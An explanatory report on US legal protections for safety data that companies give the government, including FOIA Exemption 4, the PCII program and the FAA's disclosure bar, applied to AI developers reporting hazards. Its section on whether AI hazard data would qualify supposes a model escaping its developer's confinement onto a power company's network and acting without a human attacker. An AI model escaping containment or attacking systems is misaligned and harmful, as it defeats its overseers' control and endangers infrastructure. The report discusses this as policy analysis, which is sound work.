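# Legal protection for safety information that companies give to governments, and what it offers AI hazard reporting

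## Why companies withhold hazard data and what ordinary secrecy law gives them

Several United States laws protect safety or security information that private companies give to the federal government. Congress wrote them with industries such as aviation, nuclear power and water supply in mind, where the company operating the equipment usually learns of a danger well before any official does. The protections differ a good deal from law to law. For example, an agency may have to keep a company's report from the public but still be free to fine the company over what the report describes. Proposals that AI developers should report dangers to the government have raised the question of whether similar protections would suit these companies too.

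Suppose that a few weeks before releasing a new model, a developer finds that it can discover unknown flaws in the software that runs water-treatment plants and write working attacks that exploit them. Suppose also that no law requires the company to tell anyone. If it does tell the government, officials can warn the plants and press for repairs before this model, or a rival's with the same ability, reaches the public. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case, in which a developer finds a cyber-attack capability before deployment and then works with the government to use it to defend critical infrastructure. The paper also lists "several disincentives" to reporting among the reasons such warnings may never arrive.

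A finding like this is hazard data, meaning information about a danger, weakness, near miss or accident that a company knows about and outsiders mostly do not. AI developers hold four main kinds. A capability finding, as in the example, is evidence that a model can do something dangerous. An incident is an event in which a system caused harm, and a near miss is one that could have caused harm or a loss of control but did not. A security weakness is a flaw in the defenses around a model, such as one that would let a thief copy its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers report all four. It notes that the public AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports, but only of tangible harms from systems already in use. Outsiders learn of the rest mostly when a developer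 chooses to tell them.

### Four exposures and four legal tools

A candid report could hurt the reporting company in four ways. Someone outside government might obtain and publish it. A regulator might read it as an admission and open a case. People later harmed by the model might sue and use the report to prove what the company knew and when. The contents might also leak to a competitor who wants the technical details or an attacker who wants the flaws. Kolt and colleagues describe much the same worries and add that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

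The law has a different tool for each exposure. In the table, "submitter" means the company or person that gives hazard data to the government.

| Exposure | Legal tool | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Disclosure bar | Forbids the agency to release the report to the public |
| Regulatory enforcement | Use restriction | Limits how officials may use the report against the submitter; some restrictions extend to use in court |
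| Lawsuits | Evidentiary privilege or liability shield | A privilege keeps the material out of litigation altogether, even when the other side seeks it from the company itself; a liability shield blocks or limits certain claims, such as claims over the act of reporting |
| Leaks to rivals or attackers | Handling rules | Fix who may see the report, how they must store it and what penalty follows a leak |

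A company can have one of these protections without the others. A law may bar officials from disclosing a report but still let them fine the company over it, or restrict how they use the report without preventing a leak. Most of the laws also let officials and plaintiffs use independently obtained information, meaning the same facts learned from another source. If an outside researcher finds the water-plant flaws a month later, the company's report does not make the researcher's findings secret.

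Kolt and colleagues worry that a developer may stay silent because it fears bearing the business risk of candor alone while its competitors say nothing. No tool in the table addresses this. O’Brien and colleagues also warn that companies may under-report if they fear that a given report will fall outside the legal protection, and experts they interviewed complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities are too vague. A company decides whether to report before any court has ruled, so doubtful protection may do little to persuade it.

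### The Freedom of Information Act

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966, is the ordinary law on public release. It lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records without giving a reason. The government must generally disclose what it has collected on request unless an exemption applies, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *Supreme Court Decides Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Act has nine exemptions, and if an agency refuses a request, the requester can sue and make the agency justify the withholding to a judge. Once the developer's warning reaches a federal agency, a journalist, a competitor or a plaintiff's lawyer can ask for it.

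Exemption 3 covers records that another statute requires or allows the agency to withhold. That statute must leave the agency no discretion, set particular criteria for withholding, or name particular types of matter to be withheld. Under the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009, any withholding statute passed after that Act must also specifically cite Exemption 3, which is 5 U.S.C. 552(b)(3). A new AI law that promised developers secrecy without that citation would not qualify.

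A company with no such statute to protect it depends mainly on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that the government got from a person and that is "privileged or confidential" (FOIA Wiki, *Exemption 4*). The term "trade secret" is narrow here. The Department of Justice's guide to the Act traces the leading definition to a 1983 decision that tied trade secrets to the process of making a product. A court later held that information about what features an airbag has and how it performs was not a trade secret. By analogy, a description of how a developer trained its model might count as a trade secret, but a description of what the model can do probably would not. Most hazard data would have to qualify as confidential commercial information instead.

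### *Critical Mass* and voluntary reports

From 1974, courts mostly followed *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton*, a decision of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many cases against agencies. Under its test, information was confidential if releasing it would impair the government's ability to get such information in future or would substantially harm the submitter's competitive position. *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* showed how hard that could be to prove for safety reports.

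In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an advocacy group, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a series of reports on the construction and operation of nuclear plants. An institute run by the plant operators had written the reports and given them to the NRC voluntarily. The reports drew on candid comments from plant employees, according to *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a digest in the Environmental Law Reporter. The NRC refused. According to the Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992), a district judge found in 1986 that release would impair the NRC's access to such reports. An appeals panel sent the case back because it wanted evidence of exactly how the reports' quality would suffer. The district court sided with the NRC again in 1990, this time stressing the agency's efficiency and effectiveness, but a second appeals panel was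 not satisfied either. The full D.C. Circuit then took the case and ruled for the NRC in August 1992 by seven votes to four.

The majority kept the *National Parks* test for information that a company must supply. Under its much simpler rule for voluntary submissions, information is confidential if the company would not customarily release that kind of information to the public, and the agency need not prove any harm. The judges reasoned that publicity cannot stop companies from supplying information the government requires, but a company that chose to report would probably "refuse further cooperation" after seeing its report in public. The four dissenters objected that a categorical rule ignores what the information is about and conflicts with FOIA's main purpose, which is disclosure. That objection is serious for safety reports, because people who live near a nuclear plant have an obvious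 interest in what its employees think of it, and the majority's rule gives that interest no weight.

The court did not define "voluntary", and the Department of Justice later said the ruling had "created great uncertainty". The department settled on a reading that favored disclosure, although it had argued otherwise before. Its guidance, *The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4* (1993), tells agencies to ask whether anyone required the particular submission. A condition in a contract solicitation is enough to make a submission required, even without a statute or regulation. A power to compel that the agency has never used is not enough. On this reading, the developer in the example makes a voluntary submission when it calls the government unprompted, even if the agency could have ordered it to report. If it sends the same finding because a federal contract requires test results, the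 submission is not voluntary.

### *Argus Leader* and the meaning of "confidential"

The case that replaced the *National Parks* test was about food-stamp data, not safety. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture for five years of data on shops in the food-stamp program, including how much each shop redeemed per year. According to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* (2019), officials released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 shops but withheld the redemption amounts. They relied first on Exemption 3 and a statute protecting certain food-stamp data. A district court agreed, but the Eighth Circuit held in 2014 that the statute did not cover these figures. The ruling is a useful warning to anyone drafting a secrecy law that it may cover less than officials assume.

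The agency then relied on Exemption 4. After a two-day trial, the district court found the agency's predictions of competitive harm speculative and ordered it to release the data. The agency decided not to appeal, so the Food Marketing Institute, a trade group for grocers, intervened and appealed instead.

In June 2019 the Supreme Court ruled for the grocers and dropped the requirement of substantial competitive harm. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for a six-justice majority, as SCOTUSblog's *Court gives broad meaning to “confidential” in FOIA exemption* reports. The Court held that "confidential" has its ordinary meaning, private or secret. Commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

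The words "at least" leave open whether a company needs an assurance of secrecy. The Court did not have to decide, because regulations had long promised the shops secrecy, and lower courts have since taken different approaches. The federal trial court in Washington treats a missing assurance as one factor among several, as the Department of Justice notes in its guide, while other courts have assumed without deciding that a company needs one. Courts have held that a company loses its claim where the agency has announced that it will publish the information. The Department of Justice considers an implied assurance sufficient, and would look for it in how the agency has treated similar records. That may not help an AI developer much, because an office that has never handled a report of a dangerous capability has no such history, so the developer would want a written assurance.

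The customary-treatment test could also cause problems. Kolt and colleagues observe that leading developers already publish some safety information, such as in model cards. A company that normally publishes its cyber-attack evaluations would struggle to claim that it customarily keeps them private. The test would seem, oddly, to favor a company that publishes the reassuring results and withholds the alarming ones.

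*Argus Leader* made the line between voluntary and required submissions less important under FOIA. The trial court in Washington now applies the *Critical Mass* test, whether the company would customarily release such information, to both. The special statutes still have their own tests of what is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggests that the broader exemption could make some companies "more willing" to supply information. The Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004) had already asserted that the exemption's existence encourages voluntary submissions. Both claims are plausible, but they are expectations rather than measurements.

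### What Exemption 4 leaves open

A developer that marked its report confidential, limited access to it and got a written promise of secrecy could probably keep the water-plant warning out of the newspapers. But several decisions in the Department of Justice's guide show that hazard data fits Exemption 4 less clearly than sales figures do.

One requirement is that the information be commercial, and information about a safety event may not be. In 1998 a federal court in Illinois held that records of medical emergencies aboard airliners were not commercial just because the emergencies happened during commercial flights. Another court held in 2013 that damage to a company's reputation does not make information commercial. The nuclear institute's reports qualified, in part because publicity could affect the fortunes of its member utilities. But the D.C. Circuit held in 2023 that the commercial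 consequences of disclosure are not enough on their own, which seems to weaken that part of the reasoning. A technically detailed finding about an AI system's capabilities would most likely count as commercial. A plain account of how a user came to harm while talking to a chatbot looks more like the records of airline emergencies.

Exemption 4 also requires that the government obtained the information from a "person", a term that includes companies but not federal agencies. In a 1969 case, the Veterans Administration had tested hearing aids with its own staff and equipment, and the court held that only the hearing aids, not the test results, had come from outside the agency. If a developer lends its model to a federal laboratory for testing, the results might likewise fall outside the exemption. In 2004, however, an appeals court accepted that inspectors' observations of a company's raisins,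 made during plant visits, were information obtained from a person.

The FOIA Improvement Act of 2016 also generally bars an agency from withholding a record unless it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, takes this to mean commercial or financial harm to the submitter, which brings back some of the inquiry that *Argus Leader* had recently eliminated. A federal court in California has held instead that the loss of privacy is sufficient harm.

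If the report meets all these conditions, Exemption 4 permits the agency to withhold it but does not require it to. Under FOIA alone, an official who thought the public should know about the water plants could still release the report. The Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, limits that discretion by forbidding officials to disclose many kinds of business information without legal authority. For decades the D.C. Circuit treated the Act as at least as broad as Exemption 4, so agencies generally had to withhold whatever the exemption allowed them to withhold. *Argus Leader* then widened Exemption 4, and courts have not settled whether the Act still covers everything within it. Agencies commonly notify a company before releasing its records and ask for its views, but the company cannot veto the release.

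Exemption 4 does not protect a company from regulators, plaintiffs or state governments, because FOIA only governs what federal agencies release to requesters. An agency that keeps the report secret can still open an enforcement case based on it. A plaintiff can request the developer's own copy in discovery, the stage before trial at which each side can demand relevant documents from the other. At least one court has recognized a privilege for a company's critical evaluation of itself, but companies cannot count on it. Kansas Gas & Electric raised the privilege in a federal lawsuit to stop the NRC from releasing documents, and lost in 1993 because a state court had already rejected the same claim. If the developer also sends its report to a state agency, that state's public records law determines who may read the state's copy.

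### Three special regimes

Congress and the agencies have added protections beyond Exemption 4 in several industries, and three of these are the most useful models for AI. Under the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, companies can voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security information about the security of systems such as power grids and water supplies. Qualifying submissions become Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII). The Act shields PCII from FOIA and state records requests and limits its use in civil lawsuits.

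In aviation, 49 U.S.C. 40123 bars the Federal Aviation Administration from disclosing voluntarily submitted safety or security information once the agency's head finds that disclosure would discourage such submissions and that withholding it is consistent with the agency's safety duties. The section covers only disclosure, so the agency handles penalties through separate reporting programs.

The NRC requires anyone who holds Safeguards Information (SGI), which is unclassified information about nuclear security, to protect it and to share it only with people who need it for an authorized job. The rules are meant to keep the information from attackers, and they give companies no incentive to report dangers they would rather not disclose.

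## Protected Critical Infrastructure Information: how a submission gains protection and what it gains

Congress passed the Critical Infrastructure Information Act in November 2002 as part of the law that created the Department of Homeland Security. Private companies own much of the country's power, telecommunications and banking systems, and Congress wanted them to tell the government about weaknesses that terrorists might exploit. The president had proposed a FOIA exemption for information about these weaknesses. The Congressional Research Service (2003) reported that a House committee widened the proposal considerably and included some of the protections that industry representatives wanted. The Act, as it now stands in the U.S. Code (2024), also restricts how regulators and opponents in court can use a submission. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)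 runs the program.

Suppose a water utility pays a consultant to test the computers that control its pumps, and the consultant's report lists several flaws an attacker could use. The utility would like the government to know about the flaws, though nobody has ordered it to hand over the report.

### Which documents qualify

The report must be critical infrastructure information. Under the U.S. Code, this is information that concerns how secure critical infrastructure or a protected system is, and that is "not customarily in the public domain". Critical infrastructure means physical or virtual systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. A protected system is any service, process or computer system, including a software program, that directly or indirectly affects the viability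 of a critical infrastructure facility.

eCFR's *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information*, the government's online text of the program's rule, gives the full definition. It includes actual, potential or threatened interference with these systems by physical attack, computer-based attack or "other similar conduct". The conduct must break the law, harm interstate commerce or threaten public health or safety. The definition also includes any operational problem or repair related to such interference. It includes a system's ability to resist interference, as shown by security tests or estimates of vulnerability, so a test of pump controls fits easily.

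Under the rule, information is in the public domain only if someone lawfully, properly and regularly discloses it to the general public. Information about operational security never counts as public. Business-sensitive material that accompanies it does not either, even if it is not commercial and its release would not hurt the company competitively. A submitter therefore avoids the argument under Exemption 4 over what counts as commercial.

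A submission is voluntary if the Department of Homeland Security has not used legal authority to compel it. In lawsuits under the securities laws, the U.S. Code excludes certain filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission or banking regulators, and documents that accompanied an offer or sale of securities. It also excludes information that a company submitted during regulatory proceedings, or that was submitted or relied on as a basis for a licensing or permit decision.

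The department's rule narrows the regulatory exception to information that the submitter previously gave the department itself, and to proceedings that the department adjudicates. Under the rule, the utility could describe its flaws to a state regulator in a permit case and still submit them to the department voluntarily. The statute does not contain these limits, so a court might disagree. The rule also treats applications for the department's security grants as voluntary, which is more generous than the Department of Justice's reading of "voluntary" under FOIA.

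### From the express statement to the secure file

The utility marks its report with an express statement that it is submitting the information voluntarily and "in expectation of protection from disclosure" under the Act. It adds a signed certificate that the information is not customarily public. In urgent cases, it can report orally and send the written statement, with a record of what it said, within a reasonable time. An electronic submission needs only one express statement. The rule's wording used to suggest that both an electronic and a paper statement were needed, until CISA corrected what it called a drafting error (Federal Register 2022).

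The Act protects the report only if the utility sends it to CISA's PCII Program Office or to an official whom the program's manager has designated to receive submissions.

The office must treat the report as PCII as soon as it arrives, even though nobody has yet checked whether it qualifies. The office has 30 calendar days to acknowledge the report, assign it a tracking number and point out any missing statement or signature. The utility then has 30 days to fix the defect. If it does not, the office can supply the missing label itself or end the presumption of protection.

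The program manager then decides whether the report meets the definition, a step called validation. The rule sets no deadline beyond "as soon as practicable". If the initial answer is no, the utility has 30 days to argue its case and can withdraw the report at any time before the final decision. It can also choose whether the office should return a rejected report, destroy it or keep it without protection. If the utility does not reply, the office returns the report, or destroys it where return is impractical. The utility can therefore keep a rejected report out of government files, where a FOIA request could reach it, although officials will have read it. The manager can also declare classes of information protected in advance, and a submission in one of those classes counts as validated on arrival.

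The office marks validated material with a notice that cites Exemption 3 and warns of criminal penalties. The Act did not have to cite the exemption because it predates the OPEN FOIA Act. Anyone holding the material must keep it in a secure environment and send it only by approved means. CISA checks users' backgrounds where practicable.

*Information Sharing* (2006), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, describes how access worked in the program's early years. Officials first took a course in handling PCII. They could then browse a catalog that described each submission without revealing its protected contents, and request a document if they had a need to know. An agency outside the department needed accreditation before it could store PCII. Under the current rule, contractors' employees must sign nondisclosure agreements, and a state or local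 agency needs the utility's written consent before passing the report to anyone not already authorized to have it. Federal agencies don't need the utility's consent to share the report with each other. The department can use the report to warn other utilities or the public, but it must take appropriate steps to conceal who supplied the information.

The report loses its protected status only if the utility requests this in writing, or if the office decides that the information was already customarily public when it was submitted. Later publication does not end that status, and the rule sets no expiry date.

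### What the Act protects against

| Subject | Terms of the protection |
|---|---|
| FOIA | The information and the submitter's identity are exempt from disclosure |
| State and local records laws | A state or local government that receives the information may not release it under these laws, and may use it only to protect infrastructure or to investigate or prosecute a crime |
| Civil actions | Without the submitter's written consent, no government authority or third party may use the information directly in a civil action, provided the submitter acted in good faith |
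| Other official uses | Without written consent, federal employees may not use or disclose the information for purposes outside the Act, subject to the exceptions below |
| Ex parte rules | The usual limits on private communications with an official who is deciding a matter do not apply |
| Privilege | Submission does not waive trade secret protection or any other legal privilege |

The civil-action clause is the most unusual of these. Under the rule, validation conclusively settles whether a submission was made in good faith. The rule also interprets "used directly" to include use in discovery as well as at trial, and extends the ban to drafts and copies that the submitter kept. This protection comes close to an evidentiary privilege, but the word "directly" leaves room for argument over whether a plaintiff could use the report to find other evidence.

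The rule also forbids agencies to use PCII "directly or indirectly, for any collateral regulatory purpose" unless the program manager and the submitter both agree in writing. Without that agreement, an inspector apparently could not even treat the utility's report as a tip.

Despite these protections, officials can use PCII to investigate or prosecute a crime. They can also disclose it to either house of Congress, to a committee with jurisdiction over the subject, to GAO and, under the rule, to the department's inspector general. Submitting a report does not satisfy any other legal duty to supply the same information. GAO gave the example of a facility that must give the government emissions data under the Clean Air Act.

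The widest exception covers independently obtained information, which agencies and private parties may still use as other laws allow. In 2012 Congress added that the permitted uses include disclosures under the federal whistleblower statute.

A federal officer or employee who knowingly discloses PCII without authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must be dismissed. GAO noted that these penalties do not apply to contractors or state and local officials. A contractor might only lose its contract. For state and local officials, the program office relied on agreements under which states would prosecute violators under their own laws. The Act also gives submitters no right to sue to enforce it, so a company harmed by a leak would need another legal basis for a claim.

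### *County of Santa Clara* and the submitter's own copy

A California case tested whether PCII status protects the submitter's own copy of the information. In June 2006 the California First Amendment Coalition asked Santa Clara County for its digital map of land parcels. The county, which had been selling the map, refused. The coalition estimated that parcel data for the whole county would cost about $250,000. The coalition sued under California's public records law, and a trial judge ordered the county to release the map for the cost of copying it.

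On appeal, the county argued that federal law prohibited disclosure because the Department of Homeland Security had validated the map as PCII. Writing for the California Court of Appeal in *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court of Santa Clara County*, Justice McAdams (2009) rejected the argument. The Act's bar on state disclosure covers information "provided to a State or local government", and the county had provided the map to the federal government rather than received it from them. McAdams wrote that in the submitter's hands "the nature of the information remains unchanged". The court added that if the county's own copy were PCII, federal law would let the county use its own map only for infrastructure protection.

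The county also argued under state law that the map would help terrorists find the pipes of the Hetch Hetchy water system. An expert for the coalition replied that the lines on the map were land easements, wider than the buried pipes, and that anyone could find them in other sources. The trial judge had asked why the assessed value of a San Jose house should become secret just because the county had submitted it with the rest. The county lost this argument too. It handed over the map in September 2009, according to *Santa Clara County Releases Its Geodata* (2009).

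The decision matters most to public bodies, such as a city-owned water utility, because state records laws apply to their files. Those laws do not open a private company's own files to records requests. The company's greater worry is discovery in a lawsuit, which falls under the civil-action clause that *Santa Clara* did not interpret. But the court's reasoning is hard to reconcile with the department's rule, which extends the ban on use in court to copies that the submitter keeps. A plaintiff could cite McAdams for the view that submission changes nothing about the original.

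### How much companies have used the program

The program office opened in February 2004 and had received 289 submissions by January 2006, about a dozen a month. GAO found that the office had validated 266 of them, rejected 14 and was still reviewing 8, and that one submitter had withdrawn. The rejected documents generally lacked the express statement or did not meet the definition. The office validated nearly all the submissions, so strict review cannot explain why there were so few.

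Some of the early difficulty was practical. *Pondering private infrastructure data* (FCW, 2004) reported that signed submissions had to go by mail even when they included electronic files, and the office did not accept them online until August 2005. GAO put more weight on uncertainty about what the government wanted. The department had not said which information it needed or how it would use it, and it had not issued any alerts or warnings based on PCII. Its intelligence analysts did not find PCII essential, because they worked on immediate threats and the submissions described vulnerabilities.

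Companies also doubted that the Act would protect them from leaks and later legal or regulatory action, and no court had yet upheld it. The department had missed three target dates for a final rule. Submitters could not control which federal agencies saw their reports, or submit them through the agencies they already knew and trusted. An industry council had complained that the benefits of sharing were "often difficult to discern", while the risks and costs were clear.

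There is some evidence that the Act encouraged people to share information. The department's cybersecurity officials told GAO that an infrastructure owner had supplied facts important to investigating a cyber incident, and would not have done so without the Act. State officials refused to give the Federal Emergency Management Agency information until the agency could protect it. Their submission led to general advice on dam security, which the agency presented at a workshop. These are officials' accounts of single cases, but they bear directly on whether protection changes what people will share, while the submission count does not show this.

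The final rule of September 2006 addressed two of the complaints. According to GAO, it let other federal agencies receive submissions on the department's behalf and allowed whole classes of information to be approved in advance. When the program was ten years old, the department asked for public comment on possible changes to it, according to AMWA, an association of water utilities.

More recent official documents do not show whether submissions rose. The Department of Homeland Security's *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) Office Self-Assessment Questionnaire* (2012) estimated that 80 PCII officers would answer an annual survey, which gives some idea of how many officials oversaw the handling of PCII but not of how many companies submitted it. CISA's (2024) guide to electronic submission lists risk assessments and recovery planning among analysts' uses of PCII, but gives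 no totals. The 2006 count comes from a new program under an interim rule, so it is a poor guide to how much the program is used today.

### Could a company bury a known hazard?

Critics of the Act said a company could use it to hide dangers it knew about. Suppose the consultant had found that a fault in the pump controls could release too much chlorine into the drinking water, and the utility submitted the report without fixing the fault. Customers could not get the government's copy, and a regulator who read it could not use it to order repairs. If people fell ill and sued, the utility could try to keep the report out of the case.

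The drafters replied that the Act protects only what the company submits, not information obtained independently. An inspector could still find the fault on a visit, a law requiring the utility to report it would still apply, and prosecutors could use the submission itself if the utility had committed a crime. The reply is persuasive where a regulator already inspects the equipment or requires reports about it. It is much weaker where, as with most AI hazard data, only the company knows about the hazard and no law requires it to tell anyone, because there may then be no independent source.

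Much also depends on what counts as independent. If the victims' lawyers demand the consultant's original report from the utility's files, they could argue that they are obtaining it through ordinary discovery, which the Act preserves. The utility could answer that the department's rule forbids the use of retained copies. If the utility is right, a company could make a damaging document harder to use in court by submitting it, and the critics' charge is a serious one. If the lawyers are right, the critics have less reason to worry, but companies also get less protection than the rule seems to offer.

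### Would AI hazard data qualify?

The developer in the opening example, whose model can find and exploit unknown flaws in water-plant software, would have a good claim to PCII status. The software affects the viability of water plants, and the finding concerns a potential computer-based attack on them. The developer does not need to own a water plant, because the definition depends on what the information is about. The rule also protects material reasonably necessary to explain a submission, so it could cover an account of how the model found the flaws.

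Other dangerous capabilities fit the definition poorly. If tests showed that a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, the developer might argue that the finding concerns a threat to critical infrastructure because an epidemic would overwhelm hospitals. On that reading, almost any large danger would qualify, and the definition's focus on interference with particular systems would mean very little. The program office would probably reject the submission. The developer could at least withdraw it first, which partly addresses O'Brien and colleagues' concern that companies may stay silent if they are unsure of protection.

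A containment failure occurs when a model gets out of the environment where its developer had confined it. Whether a report of one would qualify for protection depends on where the model goes. If it enters a power company's network, the report would very likely qualify. If it never leaves the developer's own servers, the developer would have to show that those servers are vital in their own right or affect the viability of some other critical facility. A company could make that case if hospitals and utilities rely on its models every day, and information technology was already one of the 17 infrastructure sectors that GAO listed in 2006. A laboratory testing an unreleased model would find the case harder to make.

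It is also unclear whether a model acting without a human attacker commits an "attack" or "similar conduct", since neither the Act nor the rule addresses this. But the definition does not mention intent and specifically includes unauthorized access to data systems, so a developer could reasonably argue that it covers a model's own actions.

CISA has not suggested that AI companies use PCII for this purpose. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) invites them to share information about attacks and vulnerabilities, but relies on a separate 2015 law on cyber threat sharing. The playbook excludes "AI safety topics", including risks to human life and health.

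Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. *The Invisible Backbone* (ARI, 2026) applies a test that CISA proposed for new sectors. Its criteria are that the sector is coherent, that its disruption would be debilitating, that existing rules leave a gap, and that coordination would help. In 2024 the president declined to designate space systems or the bioeconomy. Officials explained that space was already part of many other sectors and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough. ARI argues that AI is different because no existing regulator covers its risks on the necessary scale, and because threats such as stolen model weights have no parallel elsewhere. But much of ARI's evidence for AI's importance is that banks, utilities and government agencies already depend on it, which seems much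 like the reason officials gave for not designating space.

Designation would not change the Act's definition, which depends on how vital a system is and does not mention the official list of sectors, but it would give developers useful evidence. ARI's proposed sector includes model weights and the systems developers use to evaluate and align their models, so a report about weak protection of weights, or about an escape onto a developer's own servers, would have a stronger claim to protection. The pathogen finding would gain little, because it concerns what the model could do to people rather than how well the model is secured.

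ARI also wants designation to bring AI companies under a federal law that requires reports of cyber incidents. Any report that the Department of Homeland Security compelled under that law would not be voluntary, so it could not become PCII.

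## The aviation disclosure bar: 49 U.S.C. 40123 and its limits in court

Airlines in one Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) program search their flight-recorder data for trends that could lead to an accident. At first they let FAA inspectors read the results at the airlines' offices but not take copies, because FOIA might then have forced the agency to release them. The FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001), the rule that carries out 49 U.S.C. 40123, gives this refusal as one reason for protecting such data. The refusal is fairly good evidence that fear of disclosure keeps information from the government, because it is something airlines did rather than something they predicted they would do.

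### The findings that come first

Congress passed section 40123, *Protection of voluntarily submitted information*, in October 1996. It protects a report only after the head of the FAA, called the Administrator, finds that disclosure would discourage people from volunteering that type of information, that receiving it helps the FAA meet its safety and security responsibilities, and that withholding it is consistent with those responsibilities. A PCII submission, by contrast, gains protection when it reaches the government. Once the Administrator has made these findings, the FAA must keep the information secret "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The FAA interprets this as barring disclosure in response to FOIA requests or requests from parties to a lawsuit, and in press releases and rulemaking, with some exceptions.

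The finding about inhibition is the hardest to check. The FAA reads "inhibit" to mean "discourage", so it does not have to show that reports would stop. When a commenter on the draft rule asked for an objective standard, the agency replied that none was possible because it has to judge what the holders of the information might do.

Other commenters said the public needs safety information to judge how well the FAA does its job. A House committee had earlier argued that secrecy would not deprive the public of anything, because airlines were not giving the public this information anyway. That argument is persuasive for the flight-recorder data, but less so for information that companies would have handed over without a promise of secrecy. The FAA acknowledged that it had received "quite a bit" of information without such a promise over the years.

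Some commenters wanted the FAA to require reporting instead. The agency answered that companies under a reporting rule tend to report only what the rule requires, while voluntary programs let its experts ask questions and work through the data with the airline's staff. It did not rule out mandatory reporting, and said it would consider in each case which approach served safety better.

Information is voluntary under the FAA's rule if no mandatory program requires it and the submitter did not provide it as a condition of doing business with the government. If a regulation offers several ways to comply, what a company submits under the option it picks is still compulsory. Test data that a manufacturer submits to get a new aircraft design approved therefore does not qualify as voluntary. A voluntary program can set conditions for membership, such as supplying certain data, as long as participants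 are free to leave.

### Protection by program

The rule, Part 193 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, protects types of information rather than individual documents. A company can apply for protection, or the FAA can act on its own initiative. The agency publishes a proposed order in the Federal Register, considers comments and then publishes a final order explaining each finding. The order must also describe how staff will distinguish protected material from other material in the agency's files. It can cover all airlines or a single company. Only senior officials can sign it, and the same officials decide on any later release. If the FAA withdraws the order, information it received while the order was in force stays protected.

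The advantage for a submitter is predictability, since an airline in a designated program knows the terms before it sends anything.

The FAA has a no-notice procedure for urgent cases. The person offering the information gives a name, describes the information in general terms and tells the FAA whether they would provide it without protection. They can do this by telephone, but the FAA must put its decision in writing. The agency can usually accept information this way for only 60 days, or longer if an investigation is under way or it needs to set up a permanent program. It expected to use the procedure rarely, and often for an individual who knows about one specific danger. The AI developer with the water-plant finding is in much the same position. If people admit they would report anyway, the FAA will find it harder to justify its finding that disclosure would inhibit reporting, so the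 procedure gives them a reason to say they would not.

The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) gives an example of the findings in practice. Government and industry members of the team study hazards that affect more than one company and keep a registry of them. The FAA proposed to protect registry entries, meeting minutes and early analyses indefinitely, unless the team approves an issue for publication. To support its finding that disclosure would inhibit sharing, the agency wrote that participants "will be reluctant" to share sensitive information that might become public. It gave no example of a company that had withheld information, so the finding rests on a general expectation rather than on conduct like the airlines' refusal to hand over flight data.

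The proposed order would also deny protection to information about crimes, deliberate falsification or reckless conduct, and to information that generally demonstrates "a lack of care, judgment, or responsibility". Many honest accounts of a mistake could fit that last phrase, which reduces the predictability that designation is supposed to provide. FR Tracker's *Docket No. FAA-2025-1193* lists the proposal but no final order.

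### What the FAA can still release or use

Part 193 lets the FAA release protected information in several situations. One is to explain a new rule or policy, for which it can publish summaries that leave out names and do not describe individual incidents. For example, a chart could show how often a maintenance fault was found at each of several unnamed airlines. One commenter thought the public would learn more from actual cases, while another wanted the FAA to release no individual data. The FAA called its approach a compromise between publishing nothing and publishing so much from the reports that people would stop submitting them.

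The agency can release the information itself to correct a dangerous condition, but only if the condition "continues uncorrected". It can also do so for a criminal investigation or prosecution, or to comply with the law on warning the public about threats to civil aviation. Each program's order can add exceptions.

Other federal agencies can receive the information if they explain in writing why they need it for safety or security, promise to keep it secret and limit access to staff with a need to know. The FAA can also show it to the manufacturer of an aircraft or part that may be unsafe, but it contacts the original submitter first, except in an emergency. The manufacturer can then share it only with people who need it to fix the problem, such as its engineers or a supplier.

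If someone subpoenas the information from the FAA, the agency asks the submitter whether it objects. If either the submitter or the FAA objects, the FAA does not release the information without a court order.

Unlike the PCII rule, Part 193 does not restrict enforcement. The FAA decides program by program whether to penalize violations that a report reveals. The rule also does not bar the FAA from disclosing information it obtains independently. If an airline reports that one of its aircraft strayed into the wrong airspace and air traffic controllers report the same event, the FAA must protect only the airline's report.

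### The 2024 amendments and the review of Part 193

Congress first amended section 40123 in May 2024, through section 354 of the FAA Reauthorization Act (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 118–63*, 2024). One of the two changes to the text added a citation to FOIA's Exemption 3. The FAA already treated section 40123, which predates the OPEN FOIA Act, as an Exemption 3 statute, so the citation mostly removes a possible argument that it isn't one.

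The other change, which has more practical effect, extends the bar to any "third party" that receives information from the Administrator. The bar used to cover only the Administrator and agencies that received such information. Part 193 had already required manufacturers to keep the information secret, but the statute put no such duty on other outsiders, such as the industry members of a joint safety team. The section sets no penalty for a third party that breaks the rule.

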